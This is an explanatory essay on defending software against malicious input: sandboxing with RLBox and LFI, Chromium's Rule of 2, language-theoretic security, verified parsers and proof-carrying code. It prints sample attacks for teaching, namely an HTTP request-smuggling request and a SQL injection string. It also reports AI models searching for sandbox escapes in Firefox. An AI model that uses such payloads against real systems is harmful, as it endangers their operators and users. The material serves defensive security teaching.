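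According to Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing*, Firefox now isolates six libraries: Ogg and SoundTouch for audio, Hunspell for spell-checking, Expat for XML, WOFF2 for compressed fonts, and Graphite. The JPEG and PNG decoders from the research version aren't among them. Mozilla said in 2021 that some components share too much memory with the rest of the browser to be sandboxed, or would become too slow, which may be the reason.

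### Checking what comes out

A sandbox doesn't make the decoder's output trustworthy. Suppose the photo server sets aside 256 bytes inside the sandbox for the caption and has a buffer of the same size in its own memory. It asks the decoder for the caption's length and copies that many bytes into its own buffer. An attacker who has taken over the decoder can report a length of a million. The server's own code does the copying, without masks, so the original bug is now in the server, which writes far past the end of its buffer in the same memory as the key.

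RLBox makes this mistake harder by giving every value from the sandbox a special C++ type, `tainted`. The compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value where a wrong value could do harm. In a simplified form of the notation that Narayan and colleagues use, the caption code might look like this:

```cpp
tainted<int> n = sandbox_invoke(box, caption_length, image);
memcpy(page, text, n);            // does not compile

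int len = n.verify([](int v) {
    return (v >= 0 && v <= 256) ? v : 0;
});
```

The second line won't compile because `n` is tainted. The programmer has to write a validator, the small function passed to `verify`, which returns an ordinary number the server can use. RLBox automatically checks that any pointer from the sandbox points to memory inside the sandbox.

The compiler can require a validator but can't check that it is correct. A validator that only checks that an image's width and height are positive would accept the 65,536 by 65,537 pixel image that overflowed the C decoder's buffer, and the same multiplication error could then occur in the server. Limiting each side to 20,000 pixels would prevent this. Narayan and colleagues assume that validators are correct and say that writing them was the hardest part of the work, because it requires knowing what the library's values mean.

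A correct check can also fail if the value changes afterward. If the length is in memory that the decoder can still change, a second thread in the sandbox could replace 64 with a million after the server checks it and before the server uses it. RLBox has a function that copies the value out of the sandbox's memory first and then checks the copy.

The original caption attack would pass all these checks, since 64 is a reasonable length. The 59 extra bytes would come from inside the sandbox. If the company reused the sandbox, those bytes could be part of another customer's photo, so the company should create a new sandbox for each upload. Narayan and colleagues found that a separate sandbox for every image added too much overhead in a browser, so they shared one among images from the same website. Creating a sandbox took about a millisecond, which is a short enough delay for a photo service.

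Even a perfectly confined decoder still determines the pixels in its output. An attacker who controls it can replace their own photo with any other picture, which hardly matters, but in a shared sandbox they could also replace someone else's photo. Narayan and colleagues also leave side channels, such as timing leaks, out of scope.

The interface is still far easier to review than the libraries. Across the six libraries in the research version, RLBox found 100 places that needed validation. These were covered by 35 different validators averaging two to four lines each, so a reviewer would need to read about a hundred lines. Adding a library took a little over two days on average.

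Some interface reviews are almost mechanical. Mozilla's documentation describes libraries that store the address of a Firefox function in a global variable. This practice is safe under WebAssembly, where each sandbox has its own copy of the variable, but risky in builds that turn the sandbox off. A reviewer checks whether each function that stores such an address writes it to a global variable, and whether two copies of the library can run at once. After these checks, only two of the six libraries remain.

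Other interface flaws are much harder to spot. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes flaws that AI models found in 2026. One allowed an escape from RLBox through a gap in the checks on values copied out of the sandbox. Another affected Firefox's process sandbox, where the privileged process could treat a special number sent in a message as a pointer.

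Mozilla also looked at where the AI failed. Researchers had previously escaped the process sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit. Firefox's developers then froze these objects, much as Hardened JavaScript does, instead of fixing the flaws one at a time. Mozilla found many attempts by the AI in the logs to escape this way, which the frozen objects stopped.

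### Cheaper isolation

Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) is the most developed recent attempt to reduce the overhead of sandboxing. Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues propose adding it to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, in *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*. Some of them had used WebAssembly in Firefox and found it limiting because it can't run hand-written machine code, which fast video decoders depend on. WebAssembly also has to stop at the exact instruction that made an invalid memory access, which rules out masking.

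LFI returns to masking but takes advantage of modern processors. It gives each sandbox a 4 GB region. On Arm processors, a single instruction can take the lower 32 bits of an address, add the start of the region and read from the result. This replaces the AND and OR above, often without adding instructions. On standard benchmarks, LFI slowed programs by about 7% when it confined reads, writes and jumps. Confining only writes and jumps slowed them by 1.6% on an Apple processor and 5.5% on an AMD one.

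Wahbe and colleagues give a formula for when software isolation is faster than separate processes. The fraction of running time saved is

(1 − *r*) *t*₍c₎ − *h* *t*₍d₎

where *t*₍c₎ is the share of time spent on calls between processes, *t*₍d₎ is the share spent in the untrusted code, *h* is the slowdown from masking, and *r* is the cost of a call into the sandbox relative to a call between processes. Suppose a program spends 10% of its time on calls and 60% in a decoder. With the call times that Narayan and colleagues measured, *r* is 0.22/7.4, or about 0.03. They also found that an older system based on Native Client slowed a JPEG decoder by 22%. With that overhead, the program would lose 3.5% by switching from processes to software isolation. At 7%, it would gain 5.5%.

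Android runs its audio and video codecs in a separate process. Yedidia and colleagues put the overhead of this at roughly 50% for audio encoding. Audio decoding ran about 11% slower with LFI in a test, though encoding and decoding aren't directly comparable.

*Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2026) reports plans to use LFI for Android's media software. Researchers are also using LFI to isolate Firefox's JavaScript engine. Google's V8 engine already has a form of software fault isolation, which *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) examines. Sandboxing a JavaScript engine could protect the rest of the browser, although Narayan and colleagues had argued that it achieves little because an attacker who controls the engine can already do anything the web page can.

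The photo company may have to wait if its servers use Intel or AMD processors. LLVM does not yet include the part of LFI that confines memory accesses on those processors, according to its current documentation.

Another approach has the processor check memory accesses, so reads and writes need no masks. Intel's Memory Protection Keys and a similar Arm feature attach a key to each page of memory, and a program can change which keys are active without calling the operating system. But *Complets* (2026) points out that in these designs the code inside a compartment has the same privileges as the code outside, so an attacker who can run the instruction that changes the active keys can unlock everything. LFI can prevent this by confining only jumps, so that untrusted code can't reach such an instruction. This adds an overhead of 0.9% on the Apple processor and 4.4% on the AMD one.

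Low-overhead isolation could also extend to code that now runs with full privileges. *Kage* (Yedidia, 2026) describes an experiment that runs Linux drivers in LFI sandboxes inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The prototype handles only simple modules so far. Real drivers exchange data directly with hardware, which makes their interfaces much harder to confine than a photo decoder's.

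### The Rule of 2

A company with hundreds of components also needs a way to decide which ones to isolate. Chrome's developers use a rule that Willison dates to 2019. *The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, limits any piece of code to two of the following: untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege.

The photo server combines all three, because it reads strangers' files with a C decoder in a process that holds the key. Anyone may upload a photo, so the company can't remove the untrustworthy input. It has to change the language, as Google did with giflib, or reduce the privilege. A Rust library doesn't automatically satisfy the rule, though. Chromium requires any unsafe code to be small, sit behind a safe interface and have documentation that lets a person check it locally.

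Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that breaks the rule, but some old code still breaks it. Chromium's example is the networking process on Windows, which is written in C++ and runs without a sandbox by default.

Applying the rule requires knowing where the input comes from, which can be difficult in a large program. One of the flaws AI found in Firefox let a hijacked web-page process send a wallpaper image to the privileged process for decoding. Anyone who assumed wallpapers came from Firefox itself would have seen no violation. Mozilla says finding the flaw took reasoning about trust that is difficult to automate.

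The rule also covers only memory safety. A Rust server that delivers one customer's private album to another satisfies it completely.

When a program must use a complex format, Chromium recommends converting it to a simpler one inside a sandbox. For example, a process with few privileges can turn a PNG file into a plain bitmap, which is little more than a width, a height and a list of pixels. The privileged process then reads only the bitmap. Chromium acknowledges that the code for receiving bitmaps may also have bugs, but that code is much smaller than a PNG decoder and easier to test. It is difficult to find a format simple enough to read safely and to accept its limits. Chromium says such formats are rare for most of what people send over the internet.

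## Restricted input formats

A plain bitmap is safer to read than a PNG file because a much shorter program can decide whether it is valid. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, generalises this principle. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats the valid inputs to a program as a language, meaning a set of strings. The recogniser, the part of the program that decides whether an input belongs to that set, should accept exactly the valid inputs and finish before any other code acts on the input. The language should be no more complex than the job needs.

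The photo company's C decoder breaks the second rule. It reads a length, copies some bytes, then reads the next field, so it acts on part of a file before checking whether the rest is valid. A recogniser placed in front of the decoder would reject the file before the decoder received it, because the caption's stated length is 64 bytes and only five remain.

### Regular and context-free languages

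The simplest languages in common use are the regular languages. For example, photo names might consist of "IMG_" followed by four digits. A recogniser for these names only has to track its position in the pattern, which takes nine states plus one for failure. It needs the same amount of memory however long the input is.

Checking nested brackets, such as "[[][]]", takes more memory because a recogniser has to track how many are still open, and there is no limit to how deep they can go. It can do this with a stack, a list where only the top item can be added or removed. Languages that a machine with a stack can recognise are context-free. If the machine never has to choose between possible moves, the language is deterministic context-free. JSON, a popular text format for nested lists and records, is a deterministic context-free language.

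Some context-free languages do require guessing. Take strings of a's and b's that read the same in both directions and have an even length, such as "abba". A machine could put the first half on its stack and compare it with the second half, but as it reads from left to right it can't tell where the middle is. (Sassaman and colleagues say that every unambiguous context-free grammar is deterministic. This language is a counterexample, since a simple grammar gives each of its strings only one structure.)

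| Class | Memory needed | Example | Can a tool always tell whether two recognisers accept the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Fixed number of states | "IMG_" and four digits | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | A stack | Nested brackets | Yes |
| General context-free | A stack and guessing | Strings like "abba" | No |

The last column matters because two programs that exchange messages have to agree on which messages are valid. For regular languages, a tool can check this by running both recognisers side by side and looking for a reachable combination of states in which one accepts and the other rejects. Two machines with ten states each have at most 100 combinations. The problem is also decidable for deterministic context-free languages, though mathematicians didn't prove this until the 1990s.

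Because of the halting problem, no tool can tell for every pair of context-free grammars whether they accept the same texts. A run of a program *M* can be written out as text, one line per step, with every second line written backwards so that a machine with a stack can compare neighbouring lines. A text fails to be a correct record of *M* stopping if it contains at least one mistake, and the machine can guess where the mistake is and check only that spot. There is therefore a context-free grammar for all the texts that are not records of *M* stopping. This grammar accepts every text unless *M* stops, in which case it misses one. A tool that could compare it with a grammar that accepts everything would reveal whether *M* stops, and Turing proved that no tool can do that for every program.

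A company that puts a filter in front of its server needs to know whether the server can handle everything the filter lets through. According to Sassaman and colleagues, this is undecidable even for deterministic context-free languages.

### Most real formats have length fields

A Dartmouth College synopsis of LangSec advises protocol designers to keep to regular or context-free languages. Few existing formats comply, mainly because they use length fields. *Seventy Years of Parsing*, by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, gives the example of a number followed by that many a's, so that "3aaa" is valid and "2aaa" is not. No context-free grammar can express this if the number has no upper limit. Of the 11 formats and protocols the paper classifies, including PNG, PDF, ZIP and HTTP, only JSON and web addresses are context-free.

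Real length fields usually have a fixed size, so some of these formats are technically finite and therefore regular, but a recogniser without a counter could need billions of states for a single 32-bit length. Lucas and colleagues describe a newer class, the calc-regular languages, that includes length fields and still allows fast recognisers. The class covers the structure of a PNG file, but a separate program has to verify the checksums.

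As with Rice's theorem, undecidability beyond the simple classes rules out one procedure that can tell whether any two recognisers are equivalent, but someone may still be able to prove that two particular recognisers are. The Dartmouth synopsis therefore goes too far when it concludes that no amount of effort is likely to prove equivalence beyond those classes. Programmers can also avoid the comparison by generating both recognisers from the same specification.

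### A request with two lengths

A parser differential occurs when two programs read the same input differently. Suppose the photo company puts a gateway in front of its server. The gateway checks that anyone who asks to delete an album owns it, and the server carries out every request the gateway passes on. The requests arrive one after another over a single connection, using the web protocol HTTP/1.1, so both programs must work out where each request ends.

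HTTP/1.1 offers two ways to do this. A `Content-Length` line gives the size of the request's body in bytes. Alternatively, the sender can split the body into chunks, each preceded by its own size, and finish with a chunk of size zero. Lucas and colleagues note that the two don't belong together in one request, but an attacker can send both:

```
POST /upload HTTP/1.1
Host: photos.example
Content-Length: 56
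Transfer-Encoding: chunked

0

DELETE /albums/7 HTTP/1.1
Host: photos.example

```

Every line ends with two invisible characters, so 56 bytes follow the first blank line. If the gateway uses `Content-Length`, it reads one upload with a 56-byte body, which anybody may send. If the server uses the chunks, the zero ends the body after five bytes, and the server treats the remaining 51 as a new request. It then deletes album 7, although the gateway never checked who sent that request. Security engineers call this attack request smuggling.

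Narrowing the format would help, because if both programs reject any request that states its length in two ways, they can't interpret that length differently. The HTTP standard forbids senders to state the length both ways, but servers may reject such requests and don't have to. Rewriting both programs in Rust would change nothing, because neither accessed memory it shouldn't have.

A standard can also create ambiguity by leaving a case undefined. In *Parsers*, a talk for DARPA, Wallach (2025) points out that JSON doesn't define what happens when the same key appears twice in a record. If an album's record names two owners, one program may use the first and another the last.

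### Ten flaws from the summer of 2020

*What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) examines ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020 and how LangSec would have dealt with each.

Three were simple failures to reject invalid input. Two were in Treck, networking software found in hundreds of millions of embedded devices. In one, a malformed record could make Treck copy internal data into its output, much like the caption attack. The third was in a Thales communications module that blocked access to certain file paths. An attacker could get past the check by writing a forbidden path with two slashes instead of one, and later code ignored the extra slash.

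Several others involved valid input. SigRed, a 17-year-old flaw in Windows's DNS server, arose because the server stored a record's length in a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 65,535. An attacker could use compression to build a valid record longer than that, and the server would reserve too little memory for it. A photo crashed Android phones when their owners set it as wallpaper. One pixel's colour values caused an overflow in a brightness calculation, and the phone crashed, restarted, loaded the wallpaper and crashed again. A recogniser for the official format would have accepted both inputs. Ali and colleagues say the developers must either narrow the format to what the program handles correctly or fix the program so that it handles everything the format allows.

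The clearest parser differential was in Apple's iOS, which used at least four different parsers for XML, a text format in which apps list their special privileges. The parsers handled slightly malformed comment markers differently, so an attacker could write a list of privileges that one parser skipped as a comment and another accepted as real. An app could then give itself privileges that Apple had never granted. Ali and colleagues suggest generating all the parsers from one grammar.

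The study shows that LangSec's categories fit real flaws. It does not show what share of all flaws a recogniser would stop, because its researchers support the approach and picked cases about input handling. They also concede that few developers have adopted LangSec and that nobody had studied how usable its tools are.

### Crema and the qmail parser

A parser written in a weaker language should be easier for tools to analyse. Torrey and Bridgman (2015), in *Crema Research Briefing*, tested this with Crema, a language whose programs can step through a list but can't loop forever. They compared the C code that the mail server qmail uses to parse SMTP, the protocol for sending email, with a Crema version. They analysed both with KLEE, a tool that explores the paths a program can take depending on its input.

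| | qmail in C | Crema |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of states | 678 | 76 |
| Instructions covered | 44.5% | 62.0% |
| Branches covered | 34.0% | 37.7% |
| Running time | 31.50 seconds | 28.67 seconds |

The number of states fell to about a ninth, and KLEE covered more of the code. But the running time fell by only 9%, because solving the logical formulas for each path remained the bottleneck. KLEE reached fewer than 40% of the branches in either version, so it was far from verifying the Crema parser. The result supports the idea that restricting a language shrinks the search, but it comes from one small comparison.

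### SafeDocs and PDF

DARPA's SafeDocs programme worked on PDF, a much harder format. Wallach reports that the PDF standard is 984 pages long, and that the programme found more than 100 ambiguities in it and over 600 issues in PDF software. Each ambiguity can lead two careful programmers to write parsers that interpret the same file differently.

Some of PDF's problems concern meaning more than syntax. Ali and colleagues describe the Shadow attack, in which an attacker appends an update to a digitally signed document to change what readers see. A viewer may still report the signature as valid, because the format permits updates after signing. Rejecting all such updates would stop the attack but would also prevent people from filling in a form that someone else has already signed.

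SafeDocs produced a machine-readable definition of every kind of object in PDF 2.0, in 515 tables totaling over 3,500 rows. It also funded Daedalus, a language for describing formats. PDF requires a parser to follow a table of contents to data elsewhere in the file, which Daedalus can describe and a context-free grammar can't. A tool generates a C++ or Haskell parser from the description. According to Wallach, the latest parsers for PDF and a military image format processed billions of documents without an error.

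Wallach judges that SafeDocs showed formal methods are effective for complex, widely used formats. The parsers are good evidence for this, but the PDF format is as complicated as before. A PDF can contain JavaScript programs, and Lucas and colleagues note that no recogniser could decide in general whether those run without error.

### EverParse in Windows and Azure

Microsoft's EverParse goes further than testing and proves that a parser matches its specification. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, describe a version for programs written in C. A programmer describes the format in a language called 3D, which looks like C's type definitions. For the photo service's caption, the description could be

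```
typedef struct _CAPTION {
    UINT32 length { length <= 256 };
    UINT8  text[:byte-size length];
} CAPTION;
```

EverParse generates a C function from this description. The function takes a pointer and the number of bytes available, and returns whether those bytes hold a valid caption. The generated code compares the text's length with the number of bytes left, so the programmer can't forget to do it. In the attacker's file, the text needs 64 bytes and only five are left, so the function returns false.

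Fields can also constrain one another. A TCP header, which accompanies most data sent over the internet, contains a number called the data offset, and the data begins at four times that number. The header takes up at least 20 bytes, so the 3D description requires

20 ≤ 4 × *offset* ≤ *segment length*

A TCP data offset of 15 four-byte words in a 40-byte segment would put the data at byte 60, so the parser rejects it. Hand-written code often omits this kind of check. Swamy and colleagues cite a Linux file that parsed TCP headers for about 20 years before someone added a missing bounds check in 2019.

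EverParse also checks the arithmetic in the description. It rejects a condition that subtracts one field from another unless an earlier condition ensures that the result can't be negative. It would also reject a description that multiplied an image's width by its height without first limiting them, which would have exposed the overflow in the photo decoder.

The generated code comes with a machine-checked proof that it is memory-safe and accepts exactly the inputs the description allows. The proof also shows that the code never reads the same byte twice, so an attacker can't change a value after it is checked and before it is used, as a hijacked thread could in the RLBox example.

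Microsoft uses these parsers in Hyper-V, the software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer. A malicious customer can attack the host by sending malformed network messages from inside a virtual machine. By 2022, Swamy and colleagues had described nearly 100 kinds of message in 3D and replaced the hand-written parsers for them. According to Ramananandro's *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI*, EverParse code now validates every network packet that passes through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Stack's *Critical Hyper-V vulnerability gave RCE in Azure* describes a 2021 flaw in Hyper-V's virtual network switch, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, that researchers said could have taken down whole regions of Azure, though a verified parser would not necessarily have stopped it.

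The descriptions total 6,000 lines, and EverParse generates 30,000 lines of C from them. Verification takes 82 seconds, according to slides hosted by the IETF, which sets internet standards. Writing the descriptions for Hyper-V's networking took much longer, about one person-year by Ramananandro's estimate, because the engineers had to read documents and old code and decide which messages to accept without breaking existing software.

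AI can now do some of that work. *3DGen* used AI agents to draft 3D descriptions of 20 internet formats from their standards, then generated test messages to compare each draft with an outside reference, such as an existing parser. EverParse produces only memory-safe C code, whatever the agent writes. But the description can still be wrong, and proving that the parser matches it does not help if it is. Ramananandro therefore wants people to keep reviewing the descriptions, because old code and incomplete documents do not settle what the format should be.

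*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic Applied to CBOR, CDDL* (2025) extends EverParse to CBOR, a compact binary format, and to output in safe Rust as well as C. The generated parsers are competitive with common unverified libraries in speed and memory use, so performance is a weak reason to keep writing CBOR parsers by hand.

### When data becomes a command

Many attacks work by getting a program to treat data as instructions. Suppose the photo site lets visitors search public albums by title, and the server builds its database query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed:

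```sql
SELECT * FROM albums WHERE public = 1 AND title = 'holiday'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` turns the end of the query into `title = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`. The quotation mark after the x closes the title early, and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every album, including the private ones. Sassaman and colleagues explain this attack, SQL injection, as a mismatch between languages. The query is valid for the database but is not one the application was meant to send.

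The server could try to filter out dangerous characters, but an album may legitimately have a title like "Dad's birthday". A parameterised query avoids the problem by sending the command and the data separately:

```sql
SELECT * FROM albums WHERE public = 1 AND title = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it looks at the visitor's text, which it then uses only as a value to compare with titles. Nothing the visitor types can add a condition. (A prompt to a language model has no equivalent of that question mark.)

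Programmers have had parameterised queries for decades, but SQL injection persists because most database libraries also accept a query pasted together from pieces. Google's safe-coding interfaces remove that option. In its `safesql` library for the language Go, the function that runs a query accepts only a special type, which programmers can create only from text written in the source code:

```go
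safesql.New("SELECT * FROM albums WHERE title = ?")            // compiles
safesql.New("SELECT * FROM albums WHERE title = '" + typed + "'") // does not
```

The compiler rejects the second line because `typed` is a variable, whose contents could come from anyone. This resembles RLBox's tainted values, in that the compiler does the checking a reviewer would otherwise have to do at every query. A few programs need to assemble queries while they run, and they can use a separately named conversion that skips the check. Reviewers can search for its uses, as they would for unsafe blocks in Rust.

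Web pages have the same weakness. If someone uploads a photo whose caption contains a script, and the server pastes the caption into the page, the script runs in the browser of everyone who looks at the photo. It can then do anything on the site that the viewer can do. Google uses special types for web content too, so a caption appears as plain text unless trusted code has built it. Google's engineers have reported that this kind of flaw, called cross-site scripting, became rare in applications built this way. Switching an older application takes work because someone has to change every place where it pastes text together.

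Log4Shell shows how bad such a flaw can be in a memory-safe language. It was disclosed in December 2021 in Log4j, a Java library that many programs use to keep logs, and received the maximum severity score of 10. Log4j searched the messages it logged for expressions in its own small language. One kind of expression made it look something up on another computer, and in many setups this could make it download and run code from there. An attacker only had to get such an expression into a logged message. For instance, if a server logged the name of each visitor's browser, an attacker could send the expression in place of the name.

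Log4j was vulnerable because it accepted commands in log messages, where it needed only plain text. The code worked as designed and read no memory out of bounds. Log4j's developers first disabled these commands in log messages by default, then removed them. Capabilities would also have limited the damage, because a logging library that holds a reference only to one log file can't contact an attacker's computer.

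### Narrowing a format that people already use

The photo company can't redesign PNG, and its customers will keep uploading whatever their cameras produce. If it rejects every file that departs from the standard, some customers' photos will fail on the site even though they open everywhere else. The recogniser for a compressed format is also a substantial program, since it has to unpack the data to check it. This code is exposed to every attacker, so a proof or a sandbox needs to protect it too.

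Sometimes nobody has a usable description of the format. Wallach describes a DARPA project in which researchers used a language model and program analysis to recover message formats from the source code of Open5GS, an open-source core for 5G mobile networks. The researchers generated test messages from these formats and found 37 confirmed bugs in the code for two protocols. The bugs occurred because the code used part of a message without checking it first, for example by copying data without checking its length.

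The photo company can still follow Chromium's advice and convert each upload in the sandbox to a simpler format that holds only the pixels and a caption of at most 256 bytes. This drops the photographer's home coordinates even if nobody at the company has thought about them, because the new format has no field for them. The protection is lost if customers ask to see their camera settings and a programmer copies the whole block of camera data, including the coordinates, into the new format.

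Size limits are similar. A recogniser can easily reject an image 100,000 pixels a side, but only after someone has realised that large images are dangerous and chosen a maximum. Ali and colleagues add that recognisers can prevent flaws such as a use-after-free only if invalid input is needed to trigger them.

Other harmful inputs look normal. A request to view album 7 has the same form whether it comes from the owner or a stranger. The server can only tell the two requests apart by looking up who may see the album, and no request grammar contains that information.

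## Proof-carrying code and AI-written proofs

EverParse can prove that its parsers are correct because it generates them itself. The photo company's image decoder comes from somebody else, and unpacking a compressed image takes far more code than checking the length of a caption. The company could still run the decoder without reading its code or building a sandbox if it came with a proof the company could check.

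Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called this arrangement proof-carrying code. Whoever supplies a program attaches a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy. The recipient checks the proof once, before running the program, and needs no further checks while it runs. It doesn't matter who wrote the program or how it reached the recipient. If somebody alters the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy and is safe to run.

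### The recipient's policy

The recipient first publishes a policy with three parts. The precondition describes what the recipient guarantees when it starts the program, such as which memory the program may read. The verification-condition generator turns any program into a logical formula called the verification condition. If that formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The third part is a list of axioms and rules that determines which steps a proof may contain.

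Necula and Lee based their generator on an imaginary version of a real processor, the DEC Alpha. Before reading from an address *x*, the imaginary processor checks that rd(*x*) is true, meaning that the program may read *x*. Before writing to *x*, it checks wr(*x*). If a check fails, the processor stops, and a program is safe if this never happens. The real Alpha makes no such checks, but a program with a valid proof would pass all of them, so it behaves the same on both processors.

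Their example is a table inside an operating system's kernel. Each user has an entry made up of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a word of data. A user can install a small program in the kernel, which runs it with the address *t* of that user's entry. The program may read both words but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. With ∧ for "and" and → for "implies", the precondition is roughly

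rd(*t*) ∧ rd(*t* + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → wr(*t* + 8))

A processor's built-in memory protection could not enforce this rule, because it works on blocks of several kilobytes and does not check tags.

### From instructions to a formula

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. It starts with what must be true when the program finishes, which is often nothing, and computes what must be true just before each instruction.

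| Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| Set *x* to *E* | The next instruction's condition, with *E* in place of *x* |
| Read address *A* into *x* | rd(*A*), and the next condition with the contents of *A* in place of *x* |
| Write to address *A* | wr(*A*), and the next condition with the memory updated |
| Jump if *x* is 0 | The target's condition if *x* is 0, otherwise the next condition |
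| Return | The policy's condition for finishing |

Suppose a user's program reads the tag, jumps to the end if the tag is zero, and otherwise writes to the data word. The write requires wr(*t* + 8). The jump limits that requirement to cases where the tag is not zero, and the read adds rd(*t*). The result is

rd(*t*) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → wr(*t* + 8))

Both parts appear in the precondition, so the proof takes only a couple of steps. If the programmer had forgotten the jump, the formula would require wr(*t* + 8) whatever the tag was. That requirement doesn't follow from the precondition, so the supplier could not prove it.

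### A loop that reads *n* bytes

A loop would send the generator round in circles, so the supplier has to provide an invariant for each loop, a condition that is true every time the program reaches the top of it. In the photo decoder, the caption starts at address *a*, the file says that it is *n* bytes long, and *r* bytes of the file remain. (In the earlier notation, *r* is *e* − *p*.) The company's precondition is that the decoder may read those remaining bytes:

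for every *k*, if 0 ≤ *k* < *r*, then rd(*a* + *k*)

The decoder checks the length and reads the caption like this:

```
if n > r: stop
i = 0
while i < n:
    read the byte at a + i
    i = i + 1
```

The supplier offers the invariant 0 ≤ *i* ∧ *n* ≤ *r*, and the generator produces a verification condition with these parts:

1. On entering the loop: *n* ≤ *r* → (0 ≤ 0 ∧ *n* ≤ *r*)
2. At the read: (0 ≤ *i* ∧ *n* ≤ *r* ∧ *i* < *n*) → rd(*a* + *i*)
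3. On going round again: (0 ≤ *i* ∧ *n* ≤ *r* ∧ *i* < *n*) → (0 ≤ *i* + 1 ∧ *n* ≤ *r*)

The entry condition is obviously true. At the read, *i* is less than *n* and *n* is at most *r*, so *i* is less than *r*. The precondition with *k* = *i* then gives rd(*a* + *i*). The condition for repeating the loop is nearly as easy to prove. A careful proof has to allow for 64-bit numbers wrapping round to zero, as Necula and Lee's rules do, but *i* + 1 can't wrap because *i* is less than *n*, which fits in 64 bits.

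Without the first line of code, the entry condition would require *n* ≤ *r* with nothing to derive it from, and that is false for the attacker's file, where *n* = 64 and *r* = 5. The supplier could try the weaker invariant 0 ≤ *i*, but then the condition at the read fails when *i* reaches 5. No other invariant would work either, because the program does read past the end of the file. So the company doesn't have to trust the supplier's invariants, since a bad one only prevents the supplier from finding a proof.

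### Packet filters and the Linux kernel

Necula and Lee tested their scheme on packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network packets to pass to an application. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, where a faulty one could corrupt anything. They wrote several filters by hand in Alpha assembly language, and a prototype assembler generated the proofs automatically. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. After that, the filters ran faster than filters confined by the Berkeley Packet Filter's interpreter, software fault isolation or the safe part of the language Modula-3.

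The packet filters were an easy case because they were short and had no loops, so the assembler never had to find an invariant. Necula and Lee also tried programs with loops, including one that computes the checksum of an internet packet's header, but they considered automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

The verifier for software fault isolation accepts only code that masks its addresses. Proof-carrying code doesn't need the masks if the supplier proves that every address is already in the permitted region. A supplier who can't find a proof can add a mask or a comparison, which makes the program a little slower but much easier to prove safe. The photo company could use a policy that lets the decoder read only the uploaded file and its own working memory. Even a hostile decoder could not read the key under this policy, and it would run at full speed. The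 decoder could still pass on the photographer's home coordinates, because they are in the file.

Researchers have recently built a limited form of proof-carrying code for eBPF, Linux's successor to the Berkeley Packet Filter. Users can load small eBPF programs into the kernel, where an analyser decides which ones are safe. It rejects many safe programs because it tracks the range of each value separately. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. If the first piece takes up *s* bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − *s*, so both always fit. The analyser works out only that *s* and 800 − *s* are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two ranges, concludes that the program might write as far as byte 1,600, and rejects it.

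The researchers' systems use proofs to settle such cases. The kernel builds a formula stating that the program reaches the write and that the write goes out of bounds. An untrusted solver outside the kernel proves that the formula contradicts itself, and the kernel checks the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Most steps deal with how the processor stores numbers, and the central one is that *s* + (800 − *s*) = 800.

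The proof checker has to be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an earlier checker of about 5,000 lines and showed that an attacker could forge a proof that it would accept. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of soundness. They also proved that Keel's running time grows at most linearly with the size of its input, so an attacker can't tie up the kernel with a proof that takes too long to check.

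### Taking the generator out of the trusted base

In Necula and Lee's scheme, the recipient has to trust the verification-condition generator and the axioms as well as the proof checker. If the generator's rule for reads left out rd(*A*), every over-read would pass. Generators for real processors and languages are also long and complicated.

Around 2000, Andrew Appel and others proposed foundational proof-carrying code, which takes the generator out of the trusted base. The recipient defines what each processor instruction does to the registers and memory. The policy is then a direct statement about the processor, such as "from any permitted starting state, it never reads outside these addresses". The supplier must prove this statement in a general-purpose logic with only a few axioms. A supplier can still use a generator to organise the work but must also prove that the generator's rules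 are correct. A mistake in the generator then makes the proof fail instead of letting an unsafe program through.

The recipient still has to trust the processor definition, the statement of the policy and the proof checker. Many other people, including mathematicians, can use the same checker, so its mistakes are more likely to be found. But the proofs become much longer, because they have to start from the behaviour of individual instructions.

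### Why proofs were rare, and why an AI can write them

For decades, the proofs were too expensive to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives figures for two projects. The C compiler CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, a language and tool for writing and checking formal proofs. Verifying seL4, the small operating-system core that Drexler called "unhackable", took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, compared with about two person-years to write the code. Few companies would pay ten times the cost of a program to prove it correct, especially if they planned to change it soon.

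Nearly all of this work goes into finding the proof, and checking a finished one takes no ingenuity. In the caption loop, somebody had to think of the invariant *n* ≤ *r*. A real decoder needs many invariants, some of which describe how several data structures relate, and an expert might spend days on a single one.

The prover can therefore be a careless beginner, a hostile supplier or an AI system that often makes things up. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A company that receives a valid proof still has to decide whether the AI proved the right statement, but not whether the AI was honest or competent.

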